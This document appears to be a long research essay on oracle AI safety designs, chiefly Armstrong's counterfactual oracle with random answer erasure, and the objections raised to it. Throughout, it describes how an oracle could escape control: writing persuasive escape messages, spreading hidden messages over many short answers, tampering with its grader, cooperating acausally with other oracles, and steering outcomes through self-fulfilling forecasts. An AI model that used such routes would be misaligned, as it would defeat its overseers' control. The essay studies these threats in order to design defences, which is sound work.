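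A commenter on Armstrong's post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* noticed that the modified AI would act as if it were certain the explosives would fail, and asked why designers shouldn't just give it that belief. Armstrong answered that a superintelligence might work out that people had planted the belief, and why. The commenter also doubted that the method would help much, since the AI would still have reason to appear cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong conceded that explosives were not the ideal example and suggested that designers could instead make an oracle indifferent to the effects of its answers by sending the answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of deleting them.

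Indifference is more useful when applied to an oracle's answers than to explosives. Explosives are only one of many ways to stop an AI, and an AI that is indifferent to them still has reason to defeat the others. An oracle is supposed to affect people only through its answers, so indifference to that one channel addresses most of the danger.

Armstrong later suggested the same device for a program whose predictions of tennis matches might influence them. In *An Oracle standard trick* he recommended it as a default precaution for every oracle whose design allowed it. One reader asked why an oracle that acts as if nobody is listening would send any message. Armstrong replied that its original utility function would still give it a reason to answer. Another reader disliked the idea of a machine that believes one thing and acts on another. But the oracle's beliefs and its way of making decisions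 stay accurate. It predicts that people will almost certainly read its answer, and it places no value on what happens when they do.

Armstrong had drafted a full paper on oracles by July 2016 and published it in November 2017. His announcement, *Oracle paper*, compares the problem to one in cryptography. Alice has to get answers from her oracle without letting it pass key information to Eve, an eavesdropper. Xavier O'Rourke co-authored the 2018 revision.

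### Acting as if an event were impossible

The two also wrote a more general paper. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, count the oracle design among several ways to make an agent indifferent to something, and prove a theorem that explains why it works. They call an event "unriggable" if nothing the agent does can change its probability. Let Z be such an event, and suppose the agent receives a constant c if Z happens and an ordinary reward R if it does not. Its expected reward is

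P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × (expected R if Z does not happen)

The agent can't change the probability of Z or the constant c. All it can do is raise the expected R when Z does not happen, so it chooses the same actions as an agent that thinks Z is impossible. In the oracle design, Z is the event that somebody gets to read the answer, and c is 0.

The theorem fails if the agent can influence the event, and the same paper gives an example of what can then go wrong. A robot is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert, and later gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. People check 1% of its decisions and penalise mistakes. The robot gives wristbands to everybody because its average reward per person is then 0.99, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to those who look old enough. An oracle with some control over whether its answer gets erased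 would likewise try to bring about whichever case gave it more reward.

### The worst case

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that some answer always leads to the oracle's escape and that escape earns it the highest reward. This is deliberately pessimistic, since no real message is certain to persuade every reader. But a design that is safe even under this assumption does not depend on readers being careful or on the oracle being too weak to find a persuasive message.

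Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, an accurate answer earns 0.9 on average, and escape earns 1. An ordinary oracle would write the escape message. Better training data would not help, because even a perfectly accurate answer could only equal the reward for escaping.

### Paying only for unread answers

The counterfactual oracle's reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer and F is the quantity it has to predict, such as a share price in three months. S(F, o) is a score for how well the answer matches the result. I_E is 1 if the erasure event E happens and 0 otherwise. A question goes through these steps:

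1. Alice asks the question, and the oracle writes an answer that she can't yet see.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, which it does with a small probability ε.
3. If the device does not erase the answer, the oracle's reward is 0 and the episode ends. Alice then reads the answer.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody reads it. The episode continues until F is known, and a machine then computes the score and pays it as the reward.

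The order in step 3 is important. A reader of Armstrong's announcement suggested that an oracle could put an escape message in every answer, since Alice would eventually read one and the oracle would then collect the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before she reads it. The oracle might control the reward machinery after escaping, but the reward for that answer is already final.

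With the scores from the earlier example, the possible rewards are:

| | Answer erased | Answer read |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 0.9 | 0 |
| Escape message | 0 | 0 |

An escape message gets no reward in either case. If the device erases it, nobody reads it, so nobody releases the oracle, and the machine scores it as a bad prediction. If Alice reads it, the oracle may escape, but its reward is still 0. With ε at 1%, an accurate answer has an expected reward of 0.009, which is small but more than 0. A smaller ε lowers this reward but doesn't change which answer is best.

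*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) calls the two cases "reward mode" and "read mode". In reward mode the oracle would benefit from influencing the world but can't, because nobody sees its answer. In read mode people see the answer, but the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the same design as a diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy.

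All this assumes that erasure keeps the answer from everyone. An early critic pointed out that an oracle scored only on erased answers might still take into account the chance that its message leaks. Armstrong replied that a leak is very unlikely given an erasure, so the oracle would give that possibility very little weight until it had evidence of a leak, and people would have switched it off before then. This is a good reply when a manipulative message would make the answer much less accurate. It is weaker when the oracle can add such a message without lowering its score, for instance in the last decimal places of a forecast or in extra text that the scoring machine ignores. Even a tiny chance of a leak would then be a reason to add it. The designers therefore need a strict format for answers as well as reliable erasure.

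### What makes a score honest

The oracle's answer is useful only if the score S rewards it for reporting its actual estimate, and some natural scores don't. Suppose the oracle estimates a 70% chance that a company will go bankrupt and has to report a probability q. The result counts as 1 if the company fails and 0 if it survives. The table compares a penalty equal to the distance between q and the result with one equal to the square of that distance.

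| Report | Average score, distance | Average score, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| 90% | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| 100% | −0.30 | −0.30 |

With the plain distance, the oracle does best by claiming to be certain. With the squared distance, it does best by reporting the 70% it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report scores lower. If p is the probability the forecaster believes, the expected squared-error score is

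−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is 0 only when q equals p. Squared error is therefore strictly proper for a probability of this kind.

When F is a number such as a price, the best report is its mean. The counterfactual oracle's expected reward is P(E) times its expected score in the erased episodes. It cannot change P(E), and nobody reads its answer in those episodes, so the answer does not affect F either. With squared error, the expected score if E happens is

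−(variance of F given E) − (o − E(F|E))²

E(F|E) means the expected value of F if the erasure happens. Only the last term depends on the answer o, and it is largest when o = E(F|E). If a share price is equally likely to be 4 or 8 when nobody reads the answer, an answer of 6 has an expected score of −4 and an answer of 7 has an expected score of −5. The oracle therefore answers 6, its honest estimate of the price if nobody reads the answer.

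An oracle with the same scoring rule but no erasures has no such reason to be honest. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) observes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast can't affect the result, and notes that a 1956 paper by McCarthy states this assumption explicitly. A published forecast can easily violate it. Suppose that announcing a probability q of bankruptcy frightens investors and makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.6q. Then only a report of 50% is accurate. That report scores −0.25 on average, while reports of 0% and 100% each score −0.20, even though the true probabilities would be 20% and 80%. The oracle does best by giving one of these two false reports, and the score gives it no reason to prefer 0%, which would help the company.

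Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a prediction influences the outcome, the report with the highest expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once the report is out. In their simulations, the error was often larger than 5 to 10%. Erasure stops the prediction from influencing the outcome in every rewarded episode, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works again.

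Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky already raised the concern that an oracle's predictions can affect results, using the example of a patient who despairs at a prediction of death. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces this concern to the later paper by Armstrong and O'Rourke, which added a reward that removes the oracle's incentive to influence results through its predictions.

### Twenty-six fictional companies

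Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with an oracle that predicts the earnings of 26 fictional companies. Let x be what a company would earn if nobody read a prediction, and o the oracle's prediction. If people do read it, the company earns

actual = 0.7x + 0.6o

A higher prediction therefore raises the company's earnings. Take a company that would have earned 6. If people read a prediction of 6, it earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction is too low by 1.8. A self-confirming prediction has to equal the earnings it produces:

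o = 0.7x + 0.6o, so 0.4o = 0.7x and o = 1.75x

For this company, a prediction of 10.5 would lead to earnings of 10.5. An oracle that learned from its published predictions would tend towards this figure. After predicting 6 it would see earnings of 7.8, after predicting 7.8 it would see 8.88, and each further round would close 40% of the remaining distance to 10.5. Its error would disappear because its published predictions had raised the company's earnings to match.

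The counterfactual oracle gets no feedback from the episodes in which people read its prediction. In the erased episodes, the company earns 6 whatever the oracle predicts, so the prediction moves towards 6 and the error in those episodes falls to zero. When people read the prediction, the company still earns 7.8, so the prediction is 1.8 too low. This error remains however long the training lasts, because it never affects the reward. For any company in the model, the error is 0.3x.

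These results follow from the formula, so the experiment shows how the design works but is little evidence about how a capable system would behave. It does show a drawback of the design, which is that Alice gets an accurate account of a world slightly different from her own, and the difference grows with her influence and with that of anyone else who acts on the answer. A commenter on *An Oracle standard trick* asked what the oracle would predict for an army that relied on it. The oracle would be describing a world in which the army has just lost its forecasts and its enemies may be taking advantage of the confusion.

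One of Armstrong's colleagues had suggested using a sequence of oracles to reduce this kind of error. Oracle 0 gives no answer. Each later oracle predicts what would happen if people had the previous oracle's answer. For the company in the example, oracle 1 predicts 6, oracle 2 predicts 7.8 and oracle 3 predicts 8.88. If people read oracle 3's prediction, the company earns 9.53, so the error falls to about 0.65. But a longer sequence comes closer to a self-confirming prediction, and where several such predictions exist, small feedback effects determine which one the sequence reaches. The colleague therefore thought a short sequence might be better.

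### Questions a machine can mark

Nobody may read an erased answer, so a machine has to score it. This limits the counterfactual oracle to questions whose answers a program can check. For a predicted share price, the program can look up the actual price later and take the difference. A plan for curing a disease can be scored only if someone can write a program that tells good plans from bad ones. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* later raised the objection that the scoring machine itself has to be secure against a superintelligence.

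Armstrong accepted that making an oracle safe limited its usefulness. In his later post *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, he warned that users could not ask whatever they liked or hold long conversations to clarify what they meant. He added that a counterfactual oracle's answer might not mean anything real to them, since it concerns a world they do not live in.

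The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only when its answer is erased, which happens with probability ε. The value of ε does not affect which answer is best. If ε is 1%, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and each score for a three-month forecast takes three months to arrive. Designers could use a larger ε during training, but they would lose more answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning.

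Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that Alice must accept an erasure and not put the same question to a second oracle. Erasures are meant to show what happens when nobody reads an answer, and she would be reading one. In the company example, suppose that Alice always asks a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased, and that both give the same prediction. If ε is small, she almost always reads the second answer, so the first oracle learns to predict earnings that this answer has already raised. If the two oracles keep learning, their predictions drift from 6 towards 10.5, and the self-confirming prediction returns even though each oracle is rewarded only for erased answers.

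One reader of Armstrong's announcement proposed that the oracle instead act as if all its future answers would be erased too, so that Alice could safely ask again. Armstrong thought this possible but unattractive. If Alice asks n times, the chance that every answer is erased is εⁿ, or one in ten billion for five questions and an ε of 1%. The oracle's answers would then describe what Alice does after five erasures in a row, when she would probably be frustrated and behaving oddly. Armstrong preferred to make ε smaller and forbid repeated questions.

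### Short lists and single episodes

The low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of pre-approved answers, can handle some questions that a machine can't score, because people read its answer every time and can score the result themselves. For example, a user could ask which of eight drugs to test first and base the reward on how well the chosen drug does.

The oracle may still choose a self-fulfilling answer. If asked which of eight companies will grow fastest, it may name the one that would benefit most from being named. Restricting it to a list does not remove this incentive, but it limits the harm, since the designers were willing to accept all eight answers. The protection depends on how well they judged those answers, and the list excludes open questions where the useful answer is something nobody had thought of.

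An oracle that must choose each answer from a short list can still spread a dangerous message over many answers. With eight options, each answer carries three bits of information, so 20 answers carry 60 bits, enough to spell out about 12 letters. The designers checked only the eight individual answers, not the 8²⁰ (roughly a billion billion) possible series of 20.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider episodic reward crucial. If the oracle receives its reward for each answer before Alice asks the next question, it has no reason to accept a lower score now to prepare for an escape ten questions later. The counterfactual oracle needs the same rule, because if its reward covered many questions, an escape message that Alice read after one question could increase its reward on later ones.

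The reader who had suggested putting an escape message in every answer was not satisfied, and asked whether Armstrong was assuming that the AI would behave well. Armstrong replied that people give the oracle its reward function, so in theory they can make it episodic, and can train the oracle in episodes if it needs training. This fully answers the objection for an oracle that maximises exactly the reward its designers wrote down, but it is a weaker answer for a trained oracle, which may pursue goals beyond the current episode.

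Several low-bandwidth oracles used together can also get around the list. If Alice waits for answers from two of them before acting on either, each can supply part of a dangerous message, and both benefit if she releases them. Armstrong and O'Rorke conclude that the best questions for such oracles are ones she can divide into small parts, so that she can check each answer independently before asking for the next.

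## Objections to the counterfactual oracle, 2019–2026

The case for the counterfactual oracle depends on causes and effects. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) made these precise with a diagram that has nodes for the system's answer, its reward and the relevant parts of the world, and arrows from causes to effects. They proved that a system can have an incentive to change a part of the world only if a path of arrows leads from that part to its reward. To act on the incentive, the system also needs a path from its answer to that part.

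When an ordinary oracle predicts a share price, its answer affects the price and the price affects its reward. The counterfactual design always removes one of these links. If the answer is erased, it cannot affect the price, and if someone reads it, the price does not affect the reward. In their comparison of safety proposals, Everitt and colleagues draw tool AI and act-based agents with a similar missing link, since the answer never affects the result it is compared with.

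Such a diagram is reliable only if it includes every arrow. Critics of the counterfactual oracle have mostly pointed to arrows that its designers left out. Some have also doubted that training would produce the kind of agent the diagram assumes.

### Tampering with the grader

In 2019 Alex Turner pointed out that the scoring machine is a physical system. Nobody reads an erased answer, but a computer still stores it and a program still scores it. The output that earns the most reward might therefore be one that alters the program so that any answer counts as a match, or one that uses the program to escape. People can't catch this by checking the answer, because they have agreed not to read it. Turner also asked why designers assume they can shut the oracle down in time, since it must run for a while before answering.

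An oracle gains more from successful tampering when the answer is harder to predict, because the gain equals the expected error of the best possible forecast. If the share price is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the best honest answer has an expected score of −4 under squared error, while an oracle that rigs the grader gets 0. If a failed attempt leaves a garbled answer that scores −40, tampering has the higher expected score when its chance of success is above 90%.

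Wei Dai replied in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, which translated the design into machine learning terms. An erasure means that the device has picked this question as a training example. The computer stores the oracle's answer untouched, the true price arrives from a separate source, and a very simple program computes the distance between them. Dai first wrote that an oracle could not hack its reward under these conditions. After Turner objected, he withdrew that claim but still asked whether the risk wasn't much smaller than in a design where people see the answer before they score it.

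Another commenter argued that ordinary training would not push a system towards tampering, so the question was what goal the trained system would end up with. Wei Dai then compared a system that minimises the real distance between its answer and the price with one that minimises the number the grader records. The two behave identically until one of them gets a chance to tamper, so they can't be distinguished by their training scores. Even the system that minimises the real distance might try to change the price if it could get out of its box. A safe system would have to act as if it had no influence on the price even when it did, and Wei Dai thought this a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to find.

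Turner was right that the design still depends on containing the machine. Armstrong and O'Rourke removed the reward for influencing readers, and their argument does not cover influence on the grader. But there are far fewer ways to influence a simple grader than a person. Engineers can inspect every line of a program that accepts one number of fixed length and subtracts it from another. This advantage shrinks as the grader becomes more complicated, and many useful questions need a complicated one.

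### Useful questions about another world

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the answer may be of little use to someone who has read it. Armstrong's summer 2019 contest, which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, tested how much this matters. The rules in *Contest* offered $350 for the best question for each of his two designs and $300 for interesting ideas that did not quite work. Entrants had to say how long an episode would last and how the reward would be calculated by its end. Anyone who wanted to use several oracles on one problem had to explain why that would work.

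In Armstrong's own example, Alice has to choose among a million AI safety projects. She commits to funding two randomly chosen teams for a year and comparing their results if the device erases the answer. She then asks which team would most consistently beat a random rival. An erasure now leads to a relevant comparison, but it gives information about the team the oracle named only if that team is one of the two drawn. With an erasure probability of 1%, an erasure followed by such a draw happens about once in 50 million questions. The scheme may work for an oracle that already maximises the reward its designers wrote down, but nobody could train one this way.

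Wei Dai won the prize for the counterfactual oracle with entries that asked it to predict work people would otherwise do themselves. In one, the oracle predicts the most highly rated posts that will appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. If the device erases the answer, researchers write their posts as usual and a program measures how similar the prediction is to them. Otherwise, researchers can read the predicted posts early. The difference between the two cases hardly matters, because a sound argument is sound in both. But the program that measures similarity would be a machine-learning model, and the oracle might produce text that it wrongly scores as similar. Wei Dai suggested using a simpler measure if necessary.

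He also proposed asking the oracle for future newspaper articles, and noticed that its answers would be biased. The oracle gets no score in a future where a disaster has destroyed its grader, so predicting such a disaster can't raise its score. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the grader and a 1% chance of a milder one. The true chance of a disaster is 11%, but the oracle scores best by telling Alice it is 1/90, or about 1.1%.

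Two other entries proposed more ambitious uses of the oracle. In one of Wei Dai's, the oracle predicts what a committee would recommend doing next, and a machine then does it. This is Tallinn's "master" program with an oracle in place of the tool. Evan Hubinger proposed that the person who answers an erased question could put subquestions to the oracle. Wei Dai worried that the oracle might shape its answers to the subquestions to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Hubinger suggested rewarding the oracle only if the device erased the subanswers too, but people would then have to answer the whole tree of questions themselves. With ten subquestions to each question and five levels below the first, they would have 111,111 questions to answer.

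The contest suggests that this objection limits the oracle's uses but doesn't make it useless. Research, proofs and searches for software bugs are worth about the same in either world, while a forecast that many people will act on is not. But the best entries required long texts from the oracle and elaborate graders, which made them more useful but also made Turner's problem worse.

### Two oracles at once

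An erasure hides only one oracle's answer, so people can still read the answers of other oracles. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own forecast but people still read the other oracle's.

Suppose that the price will be 6 if people read no forecast, and 4.2 + 0.6f if they read a forecast f. These are the figures for the fictional company that would have earned 6. Let p be the probability that, when one company's device erases an answer, the other company's device does so too. If both oracles learn to give the same forecast, it has to match the average price in the episodes that count:

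f = 6p + (1 − p)(4.2 + 0.6f)

| Chance that the other answer is erased too | Forecast both oracles settle on |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 |
| 50% | 7.29 |
| 1% | 10.39 |
| 0% | 10.5 |

A forecast of 10.5 is the self-confirming prediction that the design was supposed to prevent. If the two devices work independently and each erases 1% of answers, the oracles end up forecasting 10.39, so the erasures barely lower the forecast. Neither company has broken Armstrong's rule against asking again after an erasure.

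The companies could avoid this by sharing one random device, so that both answers are erased together. But every organisation with an influential oracle would have to join, including direct competitors. The problem can also arise inside one company. Rubi and Johannes expect that operators will want an answer to every question and ask again in different words after an erasure.

One proposal is to train an oracle to describe a world in which oracles cannot exist. This would remove the interaction, but nobody knows how to produce training examples from such a world. That world would also differ greatly from the real one. Its inhabitants might still do useful safety research, but they would have little to teach about delaying dangerous AI. Another proposal is for the oracle to predict what would happen if people read the output of a simple, fixed forecaster instead of its own. This keeps the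 imagined world closer to the real one, provided that the oracle cannot influence the choice of forecaster.

Armstrong himself described a more alarming interaction, in which each of two oracles could hide in its answer the design of an AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. When one answer is erased, people will almost certainly read the other. Including the design makes an oracle's answer slightly less accurate and directly benefits only the other oracle, so an oracle that considers only the effects of its own answer will leave it out. But an oracle might reason that a similar oracle will make the same choice, in which case both do better by including the design. Decision theorists call this acausal cooperation, because neither party influences the other. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams assume agents that don't reason this way.

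The drift towards 10.5 is the more serious problem in practice, because it results from ordinary learning and doesn't require the oracles to coordinate. The harm it does depends on how strongly the forecasts affect events. By contrast, the exchange of designs requires the oracles to reason acausally, a reader to build the AI, and that AI to take control before the episode ends.

### Predicting a hostile future

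The commenter cousin_it entered the contest with a proposal in which Alice asks the oracle to predict a message from her future self. She promises that if the device erases the oracle's answer, she will wait a week and then write the most useful message she can to her past self. The message might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

The flaw, which cousin_it also pointed out, is that a hostile AI could take control during that week and write the message instead of Alice. An accurate oracle with no bad motive would then print the hostile AI's text, and Alice would read it.

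If the risk of such a takeover is 1% a year, it is about 0.02% for a one-week forecast and nearly 10% for a ten-year forecast. But short forecasts can form a chain, because next week's message may contain what next week's oracle predicted about the week after. A chain of 520 such forecasts reaches ten years ahead, and a hostile AI at the far end could pass a message back through it to bring about its own creation earlier.

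Wei Dai's post describes a related danger, in which a hostile AI or government gains control of the oracle's reward. It could promise the maximum reward for any answer that helps it to power. But the oracle is rewarded only if its answer was erased, in which case nobody could have used it. The hostile AI would therefore be rewarding the oracle for a benefit that exists only in the other branch, where Alice read the answer. Wei Dai noted that it would do this only if it cared about that branch, as some theories of rational choice recommend. An AI that already has reason to pass on a hostile text directly needs no such bargain, but it too must care about what happens outside its own branch.

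Armstrong and cousin_it worked out several precautions. After an erasure, people could stop using oracles until the forecast falls due, so that no later oracle in the erased world could relay a message. Insurance could compensate clients for the wait. People could also agree that no forecast made before a certain date may extend past it, which would break every chain at that date. Armstrong suggested shutting an oracle down without reward if a takeover seemed imminent. He thought a chain could only hasten a hostile AI that was coming anyway, but cousin_it doubted that this would hold once two oracles could cooperate.

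cousin_it at first concluded that people should not use oracles that produce long answers at all. Wei Dai found this too sweeping, because the risk depends on the circumstances and the alternatives may be worse, and cousin_it agreed. The precautions deal with chains reasonably well if everyone follows them. They do not help when a hostile AI appears within a single forecast, because its text is then the correct answer. A short horizon makes that less likely, and a strict numerical format leaves little room for a message. Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder version of the problem. If one of the options on the list would stop a hostile AI, the oracle may recommend another option and collect its reward from the winner.

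### What training leaves open

The replies so far mostly assume that the oracle pursues exactly the reward its designers wrote down. Everitt and colleagues call an agent's reward a kind of fiction once training is over, because the system then runs without receiving any. They still treat the system as if it maximised that reward, because this usually predicts its behaviour well. The assumption is least reliable in situations that did not arise in training.

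Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every effect of its own predictions. When developers train an oracle on historical records, the outcomes are already fixed, so an oracle that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it give the same answers. Training can't distinguish them, and the difference appears only when people start to act on the predictions.

Random erasures are a partial remedy. They train the oracle in the company example towards 6 rather than the self-confirming 10.5, because it can't tell in advance which answers will count. But the oracle can learn to answer 6 in two ways. It may know that people will read its answer and still try to predict what would happen if they didn't, or it may be unaware that anyone reads its answers. Rubi and Johannes consider the unaware oracle safer but much harder to build. A capable system might work out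 that people read its answers from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

Training without erasures also leaves open whether an oracle reports what it believes or picks the report with the highest expected score. With a proper scoring rule, the two policies agree as long as reports have no effect. An example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows how far apart they can be otherwise. A newspaper's AI announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and the announcement changes the true probability to

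p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

| Announced | True probability afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An honest AI could announce a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, since each forecast is accurate once people have heard it. An AI that minimises its expected error announces that a run is certain, which makes one almost certain, even though 10% would have been accurate. Rubi and Johannes think training is somewhat more likely to produce the honest policy, because that policy needs fewer calculations. Oesterheld and colleagues found that several learning procedures, including repeated retraining on the results, produce accurate or nearly accurate reports. In either case the AI could still announce 90% and make a run likely, because that report is also accurate.

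Other researchers have tried to design scoring rules that give even a score-maximising system no reason to manipulate anyone. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, added audits to the usual model, such as obtaining a firm's documents to check whether it misreported a figure, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, for questions with two possible outcomes, a suitable rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to the truth if the forecast's influence is limited. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

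*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) offers a more general solution. Two or more predictors forecast what would happen after each action a decision maker might take, and she then takes the action that looks best. Each predictor's score depends on how much more accurate it is than its rivals, so the scores always add up to zero. If two predictors give the same honest forecasts, both score 0 whichever action she takes, and neither gains by steering her towards an action with predictable results. The paper proves that only zero-sum competition can achieve this. In a toy environment, predictors trained this way did not learn to manipulate outcomes even where they would have benefited from it. The training also removed existing manipulation faster and more fully than removing the incentive alone.

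Unlike erasure, this approach lets people read and use every answer, which is a large practical advantage. However, the theorem covers only influence through the decision maker's choice of action, and like the erasure design, it describes only what a predictor is rewarded for. In their 2026 work on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues also try to avoid rewarding influence during training and, separately, to bound the chance that a dangerous predictor emerges anyway.

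Erasures also don't ensure that an oracle optimizes only its answer to the current question. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle that maximized its total accuracy over its lifetime would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions. It could use the answers people read to bring about such a stream, even if each answer was supposed to describe a world where nobody read it. One commenter thought oracles would obviously be this myopic by default. Rubi and Johannes replied that this was more likely than not, but that nothing in training favored it and nobody yet had a way to guarantee it.

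## How the three proposals led to the episodic-training objection, 2015–2019

Christiano designed Arthur to look one action ahead, and Armstrong and O'Rourke made their oracles' rewards episodic, both to make the systems safer by limiting what they would plan for. Between 2015 and 2019, several researchers noticed that developers were already training AI in bounded runs and scoring each run separately, mostly for practical reasons. Ordinary training might therefore produce the same limit without anyone designing it, and this prediction became an objection to the power-seeking argument.

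### Rating a random sample

Christiano took an early step around 2015 with his work on counterfactual oversight, in which people check only an occasional case. He defended this arrangement against Yudkowsky, and wrote in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that it looked strange but was close to how developers already trained machine-learning systems.

Developers usually collect examples labeled with correct answers, train a system on them and then release it. The system can fail if the world changes after they collect the examples, or if the examples contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. The usual remedies are to keep collecting examples after release and to choose ones that resemble the cases the system actually faces. Ideally, people would label a random sample of those cases and training would never stop.

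Counterfactual oversight is a strict version of this:

1. The system deals with a case.
2. A random draw that the system can't predict decides whether people will label the case.
3. If the draw selects the case, its label becomes new training data.

The system can't behave differently in the cases people will label, because they choose those cases only after it acts. Its record on the labelled cases is therefore a fair sample of its record on all cases. Suppose it handles 10,000 cases a day and people label 100. If it gets 5% wrong, the sample will contain about five errors a day. If it makes one disastrous error a day, the sample will include one only about once in a hundred days.

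Christiano thought most developers would never need anything so strict. He wanted to know whether supervised learning, which trains a system on labelled examples, would break down for very capable systems. A practical method that worked even in the extreme case suggested it didn't have to. He had previously expected human training to give a machine useful information but not to help define correct behaviour. Thinking through counterfactual oversight largely settled the narrower versions of that worry.

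He also noted that while he described the learner as trying to do what an evaluator would rate highly, most AI researchers would say it was learning to solve a problem with the help of the evaluator's data. He saw no technical difference between the two, so in his view people who train a system on their own ratings are already building something like an approval-directed agent.

The random draw resembles Armstrong's erasure, but Armstrong used erasure so that nobody would read an answer that could earn reward, whereas Christiano used the draw to make the training cases representative. If an evaluator rates the system's actions in those cases, the system still has an incentive to mislead the evaluator.

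### Maximising each episode separately

In *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, Christiano asked whether people could build a safe and useful AI from a good algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning. He called an algorithm competitive with a fixed way of behaving if, over any series of episodes, it earns almost as much total reward as that behaviour would. The shortfall, called regret, is what the algorithm loses while it learns. If a person would average a reward of 0.8 over 10,000 episodes, for a total of 8,000, an algorithm that earns 7,900 has a regret of 100.

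He thought it safe to assume such algorithms would exist, since any system that does well across a range of real situations could also do well at episodic tasks. His one "apparently optimistic assumption" was that the learner maximises its performance in each episode independently, ignoring how episodes affect one another. He defended this by noting that most existing algorithms already worked for episodic problems or needed only trivial changes to do so.

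This assumption became the core of the later objection, but Christiano himself treated episodic reinforcement learning as an especially hard case for AI safety. He expected a good reinforcement learner to be able to acquire resources and expand its influence, and nobody knew how to make one that would use them as its owners wanted.

In a 2016 post, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), turned the assumption into a general model of advanced AI. MIRI (2016) listed the post among its new research that September. Taylor assumed that a trained system will get a high average score within each episode, compared with other systems that have similar resources, and that it has no other abilities. An episode could be as short as labelling one picture. She wrote that her model was essentially the one Christiano used.

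Taylor inferred that such a system has no automatic incentive to influence later episodes. In her example, a system that labels pictures could try to get people to send it easier ones in future. Some invented scores show why training would not favour this:

| | Score on hard pictures | Score on easy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| System that only labels | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| System that also persuades people to send easy pictures | 0.88 | 0.95 |

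If the persuasion works, the persuader will receive easy pictures and score 0.95, while the plain labeller will keep receiving hard ones and score 0.90. But Taylor compared systems on the same series of episodes. On the same pictures, the persuader scores 0.02 less than the plain labeller because it spends effort on persuasion, so training that makes this comparison favours the plain labeller. Arthur likewise counts no benefit from flattering Hugh.

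Taylor noted that her model gives no good assurance about new episodes that the system can tell apart from training episodes. Counterfactual oversight deals with this by choosing training cases at random after the system has acted, so there is no difference to detect.

She also listed abilities that she was not assuming, including the ability to pursue goals about the outside world, such as manufacturing paperclips. Researchers had very little idea how to specify such a goal, and she saw no very good argument that future systems would probably have this ability. Bostrom's paperclip maker has this kind of goal, so Taylor's model leaves out the starting point of the power-seeking argument. She did not present this as a refutation. In another post, she wrote that Christiano and several MIRI researchers agreed that highly advanced agents will by default gain resources and deceive their operators.

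A commenter objected that a system limited to episodes could not take long-term consequences into account. The commenter also worried that if a person supplied the reward, the system might manipulate that person or take control of the reward button. Taylor replied to the first point that developers can run a great many short episodes and use statistics to bound how well a system will do in the next one, but have far too few examples of long-term plans that worked or failed. For the reward, she had in mind methods such as imitating people. The commenter suggested treating each stretch of time as an episode without resetting the world in between, but conceded that the resulting agent would learn much too slowly.

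Taylor therefore focused on short episodes because they make training practical and predictable, not because they make it safe. This supports the later objection, since even developers who don't care about safety have a reason to use short episodes. But that reason disappears once they find a way to train on longer ones.

### Shah's prediction about trained agents

Shah used the model to make a prediction in January 2019. He had already argued that a superintelligent system need not be goal-directed, and was now considering other reasons to expect that it would be. One was that reinforcement learning, in theory, trains an agent to maximise its reward for the rest of time. Shah replied that current reinforcement learning is episodic, so people should expect its agents to be goal-directed only within the current episode.

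When a commenter asked whether this was true, Shah argued that if training produced a system that also cared about later episodes, it might spend the whole current episode learning and making money to use later. It would then earn no reward, so training would select against it.

Combined with the assumptions that Christiano and Taylor had made, the episodic-training objection runs:

1. Developers train AI systems in bounded episodes and total the reward for each episode separately.
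2. Training reinforces behaviour for its effect on reward in the same episode and gives no credit for later benefits.
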